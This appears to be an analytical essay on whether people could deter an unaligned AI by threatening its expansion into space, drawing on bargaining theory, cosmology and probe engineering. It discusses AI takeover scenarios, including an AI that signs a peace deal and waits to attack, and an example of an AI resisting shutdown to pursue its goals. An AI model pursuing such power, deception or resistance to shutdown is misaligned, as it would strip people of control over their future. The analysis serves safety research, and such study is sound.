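# Threatening an unaligned AI's prospects of expansion into space

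## The bargaining situation and the three kinds of threat

An unaligned AI is an artificial intelligence that pursues goals its makers and the rest of humanity do not share. Most writing about such systems is about how to avoid building one or how to contain one on Earth. A less familiar problem arises if an unaligned AI already exists and holds real power, but so do people and the AIs that reliably act for them (together, the human-aligned side). Neither side can eliminate the other without great effort or loss. They share one planet, and nearly all the matter either could ever use lies elsewhere, since the Milky Way alone contains more than a hundred billion stars.

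An AI whose goals require as much matter and energy as possible would value those stars far more than Earth. The human-aligned side could therefore bargain by warning the AI that it would lose some of the stars if it attacked, and the AI might then prefer a peaceful division. Whether the warning could work depends partly on cosmology and engineering and partly on what goals AIs develop, and no experiment has tested it directly. The logic of the threat is older than AI and comes mostly from the study of bargaining and nuclear deterrence.

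### Copying the other side's strategy

If the human-aligned side could do everything the AI could, just as well, it might not need threats at all. The usual form of this idea comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019). *The strategy-stealing assumption* supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning money, computers, land and anything else a holder can later use for any purpose. If this assumption holds and unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources while humans control 99%, humans can expect about 99% of the universe to end up serving their ends.

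"Stealing" is a slightly misleading word here. In the discussion under the post, Christiano explained that the aligned AI would run the same kind of search that led its rival to the plan, rather than watch the rival and imitate it.

The mathematics behind the assumption comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, which concerns games in which every player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize, with the shares always adding up to 1. The games must also be symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they swap shares and nothing else changes. In a game with a hundred players, suppose one is an outsider and the other ninety-nine form a coalition. If each coalition member independently adopts the outsider's strategy, then by symmetry all hundred players expect the same share, so the outsider expects 1% and the coalition 99%.

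The guarantee weakens as the sides get closer in size, because the copying works in blocks as large as the minority. Sixty players facing forty can form only one block of forty, with twenty left over, so they can be sure of only half the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that no stronger guarantee holds in general, since a majority can lose such games. Suppose five people each pick red or blue, everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group divides the money. Two allies who pick one color each always come out ahead of the other three.

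The theorem gives no useful guarantee to a human-aligned side with less than half the world's power. Taylor illustrates this with a game in which the players who name the most popular option split the prize, so a majority that secretly agrees on a random option takes nearly all of it. Taylor also raises a practical worry that applies even to a majority. In the real world, the best way to gain resources depends on a player's circumstances, and it is not obvious how to adapt a rival's policy to one's own.

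### Where copying fails

All of this assumes that the prize stays the same size whatever the players do. In a comment sorting the possible failures listed in Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden noted that this is not true in the real world. Two of those failures depend on the prize changing size, and both matter for a conflict over space.

One is value-sensitive bargaining. For example, a minority with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority has the same weapons or better, but threatening to destroy the world in return is little use to people who want it to survive. The outcome of such a standoff is hard to predict, and the minority's share of resources is a poor guide to it. Christiano agreed in the comments that a party that wants a barren universe would have an advantage, since it loses nothing by carrying out the threat.

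The other problem is recklessness. Suppose a gamble carries a 1% risk of destroying everything and otherwise gives one more percentage point of the future to the side that takes it. A side that holds 1% would raise its expected share to 1.98% by taking it. The side that holds 99% could copy the gamble and reach 100%, but it has much more to lose, and the 1% risk would leave its expected share at 99%. Christiano thought this the lesser problem because he believed deliberate extinction is much easier to bring about than accidental extinction. Wei Dai argued with him at length under the post and thought it unjustified to treat successful strategy-stealing as the default.

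In Christiano's example, the unaligned AI makes the threat. But the human-aligned side can use the same gap in the theorem if it can put at risk something the AI wants. For an AI that cares little about Earth, that is the prospect of expanding into space.

### Three ways to threaten the stars

A *threat to contest* is a threat to race the AI for the same stars. People would send probes, small spacecraft that use local material on arrival to build industry and more probes. The AI would not get any star system that human-aligned probes reached first and held. People could easily make the AI believe this threat, because they might well want those stars anyway. But that also weakens the threat, because if people are going to race for every star whatever the AI does, the AI gains nothing by behaving well.

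A *threat to deny* is a threat to stop the AI from launching or settling. Carrying it out leaves the stars intact, so the human-aligned side can still use them later. It also requires the most control, since a single probe that gets through can start an industry that builds more.

In a *threat to despoil*, the human-aligned side threatens to destroy resources or use them up so that the AI cannot have them. It can do this without holding any territory. But its own members may value those resources greatly, so the AI has good reason to question whether they would carry out the threat.

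Military theorists draw a related distinction between denial and punishment. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Keisuke Nakao, 2019) describes a defender that divides its forces between the two before a war. Denial disrupts the attacker's army, which makes the defender more likely to repel it, while punishment damages what the attacker's civilians value, so the attacker loses more by attacking. Despoiling is punishment in this sense. Denial of space differs from Nakao's denial because it may have to work after the AI has already won on Earth. Contesting mixes denial and punishment, since it takes stars from the AI and gives them to somebody else.

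### Ability, belief and restraint

Whichever threat the human-aligned side chooses, it must be able to carry the threat out, and the AI must believe that it would. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the difference in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist walks safely past the London police with nitroglycerin in his jacket and one hand on a detonator. He explains that he is protected by the policemen's belief that he would use the explosive, not by the explosive itself. If they believe it, it hardly matters that he would die too. Similarly, if the AI believes a threat to ruin stars that both sides want, it hardly matters that the human-aligned side would also lose them.

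Schelling's other requirement, which is easier to forget, is that the threatener must promise not to act if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only together with "And if you stop I won't." Without the second half, the target has no choice to make. According to the economist Roger Myerson's *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (2018), the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability that the threatener acts if provoked, minus the probability that it acts anyway. Myerson thinks that weak countries usually have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, while strong countries have more trouble convincing others of their restraint.

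According to Myerson, states keep their word mostly to protect their reputations. That incentive would be weak in a war for the whole future, because a side that had lost Earth would face no later crises in which a reputation for reliability could help it. So the human-aligned side would probably have to build its commitments into machinery in advance, like the generals Schelling describes who burn the bridges behind their own troops.

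The promise of restraint needs something similar. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concerns how the United States might reassure its rivals if AI gave it overwhelming superiority. It discusses costly signals, which show intentions or change incentives through the sacrifice they involve, and foreclosure guarantees, which put the feared action out of reach. Foreclosure guarantees fit badly here, because a human-aligned side that gave up all means of harming the AI's prospects would also give up the threat. It would instead need a device that can act only after an attack.

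### The condition for deterrence

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, applies the bargaining model of war, a standard tool of political science, to humans and AIs. Two parties, A and B, divide a pot of resources worth 1, of which A now holds a share q. War gives A the whole pot with probability p, but the fighting destroys a fraction d of it. A therefore expects p(1 − d) from war, and prefers war only if that is more than q. With even odds and a fifth of the pot destroyed, A expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and so does B. Any division that gives each of them more than 0.4 is better for both than fighting, so A's share can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a range as wide as the 0.2 that war would destroy.

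The room for a deal almost disappears when the two sides are bargaining over other stars, because a war could ruin Earth and leave the galaxies unchanged. An AI that values distant resources would lose little it cares about in the ordinary destruction of war, so if it had a 60% chance of winning, it would accept no less than about 60% of the stars. Threatening the stars is meant to restore the room for a deal by putting those resources at risk in a war.

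Suppose the AI values resources linearly, so that a sure half of the stars is worth the same to it as an even chance of all of them. In peace it gets a share s. In a conflict it wins everything with probability p and otherwise gets nothing. The human-aligned side threatens to remove a fraction d of those winnings, and the AI puts a probability r on the human-aligned side carrying out the threat and succeeding. Conflict is then worth p(1 − rd) to the AI, and the threat deters it if

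s ≥ p(1 − rd).

For peace to be at least as good as conflict for the AI, rd must be at least 1 − s/p. If p = 0.6 and the AI is offered s = 0.3, conflict without a threat is worth twice as much to it as peace, so rd must reach 0.5. If the AI is 60% confident that the threat would be carried out (r = 0.6), d must be at least 0.5/0.6, which means the threat must remove about 83% of the prize.

| AI's chance of winning (p) | AI's share in peace (s) | Required rd | Part of the prize a threat must remove if r = 0.6 |
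|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 28% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 83% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.83 | more than all of it |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.67 | more than all of it |

Where the last column reads "more than all of it", no threat is enough if the AI gives it only a 60% chance of being carried out. Raising the AI's peaceful share from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the necessary damage from 83% to 28%, and making this better offer may well be easier than finding a way to ruin most of the reachable universe.

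The same calculation can include Myerson's point about restraint. If the AI sees some chance that the human-aligned side will take or ruin the stars even if the AI keeps the peace, then peace is worth less than 0.3 to it. If that chance is 10%, the threat in the worked example has to remove about 92% of the prize instead of 83%. At 20% the threat has to remove the whole prize, and above 20% it fails however destructive it is.

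### What the condition leaves out

The condition assumes that both sides agree on p, r and d. Goldstein gives many reasons to doubt that humans and AIs would agree even on p. They have no earlier wars to learn from, weapons that work against one may be useless against the other, and both have a motive to bluff. In the worked example, an AI that put its chances of winning at 0.8 when they were 0.6 would value conflict at 0.4, and would attack. Because nobody has ever fought over a star, estimates of r and d would be even less reliable.

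It also assumes two parties of roughly comparable strength. Goldstein sets aside AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans, because strategic models don't apply to a relationship like the one between people and the ants whose hills they step on. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) covers some of these cases. It starts from a benchmark in which humans can impose credible sanctions on a superintelligence, then considers one too powerful to sanction but with rivals, one without rivals, and finally one with no long-term stake in humanity. A threat to an AI's expansion into space belongs with the benchmark. If p is close to 1, the condition reduces to s ≥ 1 − rd, and the bargain depends on a threat that still works after humanity has lost.

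Linear value is another simplifying assumption. An AI that valued each additional galaxy less than the last would accept a smaller guaranteed share, while one that wanted all or nothing might refuse any share. The condition also gives only the minimum the AI would accept, and who gets the rest depends on bargaining power. In the model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), an AI with strong bargaining power and no concern for humans pushes them below their baseline even if it depends on them completely.

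The most serious omission is probably that the condition describes a single choice, while AIs keep improving. Say the two sides settle on s = 0.3 when p is 0.6, and p later climbs to 0.9. A threat the AI thinks is 60% likely to be carried out now fails even if it would remove the entire prize, because conflict is worth 0.36 to the AI and the agreement only 0.3. An AI that foresees this can sign the agreement and wait. A human-aligned side that foresees it has a reason to attack first, which political scientists call preventive war. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* describes the same commitment problem and adds that humans may not know how capable the AI has become.

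Dividing the stars could itself cause such a shift. Goldstein mentions the Golan Heights in 1967, where no bargain was possible because the high ground would give a decisive advantage to whichever side held it. Star systems are valuable partly because their owner can build more probes and weapons there, so an AI that received 30% of them in a peace settlement could use them to try to take the rest.

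## How much of the universe can be reached, and what delay costs

In the deterrence condition, a threat is measured by the fraction of the AI's potential gains from space that it would remove. Cosmologists can estimate fairly well how much of the universe can be reached and how fast that amount shrinks with delay. How hard it would be to claim is less certain, because that depends on machines nobody has built.

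### Why expansion limits reach

The expansion of space is speeding up. In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, a constant dark energy drives the acceleration, and distances between far-off galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 smaller or similar galaxies together in the Local Group, and everything outside the group is drifting away.

A light signal leaving Earth today therefore closes less and less of the gap to a distant galaxy with each year of travel. Cosmologists keep track of this with comoving distance, which uses a grid that stretches along with space, so that galaxies stay at nearly fixed positions on it. If a(t) is the scale of the universe at time t, with today's scale set to 1, the total comoving distance that light can still cover is

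R = c ∫ dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future.

Because a(t) eventually grows exponentially, R is finite, and nothing that leaves Earth now can ever reach a galaxy currently farther away than R. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts R at 16.5 billion light-years. The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, uses 16.6 billion. Ord estimates that the region within R contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

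Real probes would reach less than light could. A probe that maintains a constant fraction f of the speed of light covers f times the distance light does, and so f³ times the volume. At 10% of light speed, it could reach only a thousandth of the matter. To maintain its speed, it would have to fire its engines along the way or stop and relaunch, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes.

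It is also unclear how much of the matter is usable. Ord notes that about 98% of it is either dark matter or gas spread extremely thinly between galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either. An AI that could use both might have about fifty times as much matter to work with as one that could use only the rest.

Some of the reachable universe may also be worthless to some AIs. Olson treats R as a limit on the outward trip and the signal home combined. For a colony at distance D, the trip uses D/v of R, where v is the probe's speed as a fraction of light speed, and the signal uses another D. For probes close to light speed, that limits two-way projects to half the maximum distance, or one eighth of the volume. Probes can settle the other seven eighths, but no signal from there would ever reach home. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even an AI that cared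 only about its home planet would gather distant resources, for extra computing power and stronger defenses. Olson's calculation limits that argument, because such an AI would gain nothing from galaxies beyond the halfway point, and threatening its access to them would not influence it.

Whether there is a limit depends on how dark energy behaves. Ord classifies the possibilities by w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant, as in ΛCDM. If w is between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies is reachable. If w is above −1/3, there is no limit. If w is below −1, expansion tears the universe apart in a finite time.

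Recent observations have made it less certain that dark energy is constant. A catalog of almost 3,000 exploding stars indicates that it is changing over time (Lea, 2026, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*), and the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model either (Quanta Magazine, 2026, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*). However, three months before the supernova report, Lea described evidence that the acceleration continues (2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*). A modest departure from w = −1 would leave the limit on what can be reached roughly unchanged. If dark energy faded enough for the acceleration to stop, more galaxies would stay within reach, and even less would be lost by delaying than now appears. The exception is a collapse of the whole universe, which would give every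 long-term plan a deadline, but Schilling calls this a remote possibility (2026, *Dark energy could be fading*).

### A plan for launching everything at once

The best-known engineering estimate comes from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They worked out how humanity might send probes to every galaxy within range, in order to show that the absence of visible aliens is more puzzling than people think, because a civilization in any of millions of galaxies could have reached Earth by now.

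The plan begins on Mercury with one square kilometer of solar panels. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into space, where factories turn it into thin mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight ends up as useful power, that a tenth of that goes into lifting material, that half the planet is suitable for making collectors and that each batch takes five years to process and place. Under these assumptions, growth is exponential and Mercury is gone after about 31 years, with most of its mass disappearing in the last four. Half of Mercury provides plenty of material, enough to cover a sphere as wide as its orbit with a layer of iron half a millimeter thick.

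The replicator is the part of the probe that must reach the target galaxy and do the building there. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on a mass of 30 grams, including the AI that runs it. They justify such a small machine partly by pointing to the acorn, which weighs a gram and is already a solar-powered device that builds a large structure and makes more acorns. Their upper bound is 500 tons, from a detailed 1980 design by Robert Freitas.

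The replicator also has to stop, and the rocket that stops it makes up nearly all of the probe. The fuel needed rises very steeply with speed. A fission rocket that brakes a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light weighs about 31 tonnes at launch. To brake it from 99% of light speed, the rocket would need to be heavier than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each type of rocket to a speed it can brake from.

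| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Probe mass | Target galaxies | Probes per galaxy | Solar output needed | Same, with a 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
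| No rocket (cosmic expansion slows the probe) | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The plan uses coilguns to launch the probes. These are long rows of electromagnets that stay in the solar system, so the probes carry no fuel for speeding up. Lasers or particle beams might also work. Each probe flies straight to its own galaxy instead of hopping from star to star. After landing, it builds collectors and sends a second wave of probes to the surrounding stars, so two or three stages would cover everything.

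The six hours in the title are the launch time for the fusion version. A probe's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), and at 80% of light speed γ is 1.67. A 15-tonne probe at that speed has 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, so sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which a sixth reaches the probes after losses in collection and in a launcher that wastes half its power. At that rate, launching them all takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

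### Which parts of the plan are secure

The energy budget relies on well-established quantities: the Sun's output, Mercury's mass, the energy in nuclear fuel and the kinetic energy of a fast object. No physical law rules out an efficient coilgun. But the machines are assumptions, and nobody has built a general-purpose replicator of any size, let alone one that weighs 30 grams and still works after billions of years in space. The rockets must also come close to the theoretical limits of their fuels, with the fission version extracting 90% of the available energy. Armstrong and Sandberg defend the replicators on the general principles that people can eventually do whatever nature does and that any task that can be performed can be automated. The second principle is easier to accept when the builder is itself a highly capable AI.

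"Eternity in Six Hours" names rocket efficiency and dust as its weakest points. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a trillionth of a kilogram hits with the force of a grenade. The paper estimates that about one in 31 probes with a cross-section of one square centimeter would survive the longest journey, so it proposes sending 40. The survival rate falls exponentially with the amount of dust, and ten times as much dust would reduce it to roughly one in 700 trillion.

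The one-square-centimeter figure is also hard to believe for the heavier probes. At the density of iron, a 15-tonne probe that narrow would be a needle about 19 kilometers long. A thicker probe would hit more dust, though it could carry shielding, which the calculation leaves out. Dust is much denser inside galaxies, and Armstrong and Sandberg concede that probes may have to leave from staging points thousands of light-years from the Sun.

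These problems matter less to the bargaining question than they may seem. If the replicator had to weigh 500 tons, a fusion launch would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output instead of six hours' worth, but an AI that waited that long would lose only about two millionths of the reachable universe. A low speed limit would reduce its reach far more. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, an AI restricted to half the speed of light reaches less than 3% of the galaxies it could reach at 99% of the speed of light.

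### What a delay costs

The worry that delay wastes an enormous number of potential lives goes back to Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. An advanced civilization could use the starlight now going into empty space to support worthwhile lives. For the Virgo Supercluster, which has roughly 10¹³ stars, Bostrom assumed that computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second. If simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, every second of delay loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. With biological humans instead of simulated ones, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

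Bostrom nevertheless argued against hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while a catastrophe could take away all of it. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Ord's figures measure a different loss, whole galaxies becoming unreachable. The radius of the reachable region, about 16.5 billion light-years, shrinks by about one light-year per year. Because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the region loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. This amounts to about three galaxies a year.

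| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0000002% | about 30 |
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | about 3,000 |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 30 to 40 million |
| 1 billion years | about 20% | about 4 billion |
| 10 billion years | about 80% | about 16 billion |

The percentages hardly change for slower probes, as long as they travel at 2% of light speed or more. The starlight that concerned Bostrom adds little to them. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass over their lifetimes, so a civilization that could extract energy from the rest, for instance by dropping matter into black holes, would have lost very little.

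An AI might gain from waiting if it used the time to improve its probes. The volume of space it could reach grows with the cube of probe speed, so probes that were 0.07% faster would make up for a delay of 10 million years.

Delay is therefore an extremely weak threat against an AI that doesn't discount the future and has no rival ready to take the galaxies while it waits. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of winning a conflict and is certain that its defeated enemies could delay its expansion by 10 million years. The smallest share of the stars it would accept in a peaceful deal falls from 60% to 59.88%. Even a delay of 10 billion years would cause slightly less than the 83% loss needed in the earlier example, where an AI is offered 30% of the stars.

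By the same numbers, an AI that agreed not to launch anything for a thousand years would give up only one part in 5 million of its prospects. Bostrom's reasoning implies that it should prefer this delay to even a small extra risk of losing everything.

### The case for waiting a trillion years

Some AIs might choose to wait far longer than anyone could force them to. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković propose that advanced civilizations may be "aestivating", or sleeping through the hot season. They start from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid much of this energy use with reversible operations, but correcting errors and clearing memory still require erasure.

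Getting rid of the resulting heat takes the least energy when it is released into the coldest surroundings available. At present that is the cosmic background radiation, at about 2.7 kelvin. As space expands, the background cools, and after about 1.4 trillion years it will settle near 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A joule saved until then would power about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. On these figures, the mass of the Earth used then would support more computation than the entire observable universe used now.

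The full multiplier is probably out of reach even if the argument is right. In the coldest conditions, a computer the size of a supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to shed the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues regard about 10⁻⁸ kelvin as more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects rather than heat set the error rate. The universe will be that cold in about 270 billion years, and the multiplier would then be a few hundred million.

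Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that a civilization can erase bits without using the background radiation. Erasing a bit means moving disorder out of the computer and into something else. A heat engine running between any two bodies at different temperatures can power the erasure and deposit the disorder in the colder one. The universe today is full of such imbalances, and each bit of order in them can be used to erase one bit, however warm the background is. Waiting gains nothing until a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every imbalance in it.

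The aestivation argument applies only then, and even at that stage Bennett and colleagues see a way around it. The civilization could enclose some of the background radiation in a large container and run a heat engine between its own warmer matter and the colder radiation inside. The engine would power more erasures and deposit the disorder in the enclosed radiation until the matter and radiation reached the same temperature. The civilization could then repeat the process with a new container. Building the containers' walls takes matter, so the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to seize matter, including matter that is otherwise useless. Sandberg confirmed that Bennett and colleagues had summarized the original argument fairly. They warn that their model is crude and that details of a real expanding universe might upset both sides' conclusions. Still, their main point needs only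 textbook thermodynamics, and it makes the 10³⁰ figure a poor basis for a strategy.

### Delay, early use and permanent loss

The dispute affects which threats would hurt an AI that wants computation. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, the AI should claim matter early and use it late. Forcing it to consume a galaxy's resources now would deprive it of nearly all the computation that galaxy could have supported, even if all the energy went into useful work. Such an AI might prefer a billionth of the stars in peace to all of them after a struggle that made it use them early. If Bennett and colleagues are right, early computation is as good as late computation, and the AI would lose only the resources that were used in fighting or destroyed.

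On either view, an AI that permanently lost a galaxy would lose everything the galaxy would have provided. If the objection is right, the AI has slightly more to lose, because it would have a use for inert matter that it might otherwise have ignored.

A patient AI would also have to protect its holdings while it waited. Sandberg and colleagues expect a sleeping civilization to leave automated guards to stop latecomers from using up its resources. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut off each group of galaxies from all the others, so no attack will be able to cross between them. A threat to ruin the AI's galaxies from outside their group would have to be carried out before then, but an enemy that already held territory in the same group could remain a danger indefinitely.

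## Whether an unaligned AI would value distant resources

A threat to take galaxies away can influence only an AI that wants them. The usual reason for expecting AIs to want them is that more energy, materials and computers help with almost any goal, so an AI has a reason to acquire them even if it has no desire for power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of an AI that manages a supply chain. It might line up backup suppliers, hold on to its own computers because they let it respond faster, and resist being shut down at a critical moment.

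The argument that an unaligned AI would value distant resources requires the AI to count a result a billion light-years away as much as the same result here, and to care about results that arrive billions of years from now. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, anywhere and at any time, meets both conditions. But an AI that wants Earth's supply chains to run smoothly for the next decade doesn't need another galaxy. It might take a few asteroids as spare capacity if it lost nothing by doing so, but it would have little reason to start a war over them.

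### Four shapes of preference

How much an AI would risk for more resources depends on how the value it places on them grows with the amount. Suppose, as before, that an AI has a 60% chance of winning everything in a conflict and otherwise gets nothing.

The deterrence condition assumed linear preferences, under which the billionth star is worth as much as the first. A threat certain to ruin half the stars therefore halves the value of winning. This AI accepts no less than 60% of the stars, and Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, adds that an AI with linear preferences might not believe so large an offer.

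A satiable AI would get most of the value it could from a small amount of resources. Suppose x solar systems are worth 1 − e^(−4.6x) to it, so that one provides 99% of the value of the whole reachable universe. If a conflict were worth 0.6 to this AI, it would accept a fifth of a solar system instead of fighting. If people threatened to destroy every star except the Sun, and the AI was certain they would do it, the value of a conflict would fall only to 0.594.

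Thornley and MacAskill recommend training AIs to have preferences of this kind over money, with the value of w dollars equal to 1 − e^(−0.01w). An AI with those preferences would prefer a 51% chance of receiving $394 to a 50% chance of ruling the universe. A larger offer would add little, so the AI would accept a deal only if it thought payment was more likely than victory. People facing such an AI would do better to build a record of keeping promises than to prepare threats against its expansion into space.

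An AI might also discount the future. At 1% a year, something two million years away keeps about 10⁻⁸⁶⁴³ of its value, and reaching Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take longer than that even at the speed of light. Distant galaxies have far too few stars to make up for such a discount. Nearby stars would keep much more of their value. There are roughly 0.004 stars per cubic light-year around the Sun. If probes travel at close to the speed of light and the AI discounts each star by its travel time, the stars around the Sun are together worth as much to it as about 100,000 solar systems available immediately. At a tenth of light speed, they are worth as much as about 100.

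So an AI that discounts the future may still want to expand, and delay is a far greater threat to it than to a patient AI. In the earlier example, even a delay of 10 billion years was not quite enough to deter a patient AI, but a delay of 180 years would deter one that discounts at 1% a year.

Finally, value might grow faster than the amount of matter. One physical reason is that all useful activity creates disorder, which has to go somewhere, and the amount a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass. An AI that wanted to do as much computing as possible might therefore find twice the matter four times as useful. It would value 30% of the matter at only 9% of the whole, and without a threat it would not settle for less than 77%. If it thought a threat 60% likely to be carried out, no amount of threatened destruction would make it accept 30%. To make it accept half, the threat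 would have to remove 83% of the prize, compared with 28% for a linear AI.

In theory, the AI and people could avoid this by pooling their matter. If the AI has 30% of the matter and people have 70%, two separate black holes can hold only 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58 of what a single combined one could. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing joint gains, gives each party the average of what it adds by joining first and by joining last. For the AI those amounts are 0.09 and 0.51, so it would receive 30% of the combined capacity instead of 9%. But matter from separate galaxies is very hard to bring together, and each side would have to trust the other with the black hole.

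| Shape of preference | Least the AI accepts without a threat | Value of winning lost if half the stars are ruined | Value of winning lost if expansion starts 70 years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60% of the stars | 50% | about a millionth of 1% |
| Satiable | a fifth of a solar system | almost none | almost none |
| Discounting at 1% a year | 60% of the stars, weighted by how soon it can reach them | almost none if they are the farthest half, almost all if they are the nearest | 50% |
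| Growing with the square of matter | 77% of the stars | 75% | about three millionths of 1% |

### Values like a locust's

All four of these AIs want resources to do something with them. In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described agents with "locust-like" values, meaning agents that pursue growth and consumption for their own sake. A paperclip maximizer that reaches a new galaxy wants to turn it into paperclips, whereas a locust-like agent might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

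This matters for bargaining because most deals work by avoiding waste. If a race would use up much of what both sides want, people and a paperclip maximizer both gain from agreeing to slow down. A locust doesn't see burning resources as a loss, so people have nothing to offer it in exchange for stopping. It may also enjoy building weapons, in which case it wouldn't want to limit arsenals either. A locust could still care about being kept from expanding at all, since expansion is what it wants. But warning it that a conflict would use up vast resources might not deter it, even though the prospect of such losses is a large part of what usually deters conflict.

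Carlsmith introduces locusts mainly to show how the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and leaves open whether they are realistic. The most plausible route to them in the talk is selection, in which competition pushes values toward growth over time because agents that begin to value growth for itself may outcompete agents that value it only as a means. This is a stronger reason to worry about locusts in the long run than to expect the first powerful unaligned AI to be one. The damage locusts could do also depends on the physics of space settlement, on which Carlsmith claims no expertise. One commenter thought it about 80% likely that holding a star system will be much easier than taking it, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value.

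Carlsmith is also unsure that a universe of locusts would be as bleak as it sounds. The locusts would have to build spaceships and keep getting smarter, and if any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. They might also form a varied and changing ecosystem instead of endless copies of one thing. Carlsmith is less hopeful about kindness, since cooperating out of self-interest gives nobody a reason to be nice to the weak. He compares such a future to nature today, about which people have mixed feelings, and concludes that it could be bad enough to justify limits on competition. Enforcing those limits would also be dangerous, because it would take a frightening degree of control.

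### What language models choose

Researchers can't test whether a future AI would value distant galaxies, but they have tested how current models choose between smaller outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models, in both orders, and required each model to pick one. They then fitted a set of scores, or utilities, to each model's choices. The fit was better for larger models. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the cases sampled.

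When the outcomes were different quantities of the same good, utility usually rose with the logarithm of the quantity, so each doubling added the same amount. An AI that valued stars this way would be fairly easy to satisfy. Suppose it keeps one solar system if it loses a conflict and gains 10²² stars if it wins. With a 60% chance of winning, it would accept about 16 trillion stars instead of fighting, less than two billionths of the total. Ruining half the stars would reduce the value of winning by only about 1.4%.

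Mazeika and colleagues also scored the outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. More capable models tended to dislike gaining power by force, with a few exceptions. Models of all sizes moderately favored gaining power by other means, as well as outcomes in which AIs like themselves multiplied. This last preference is the closest thing in the study to a wish to expand, and the researchers call that part of their work preliminary.

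In a test of patience, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between $1,000 immediately and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. Its choices followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward delayed by time t keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value. Exponential discounting, which takes off the same percentage every year, fitted poorly. The two curves can look similar over five years, but they differ enormously over the time it takes to reach another galaxy.

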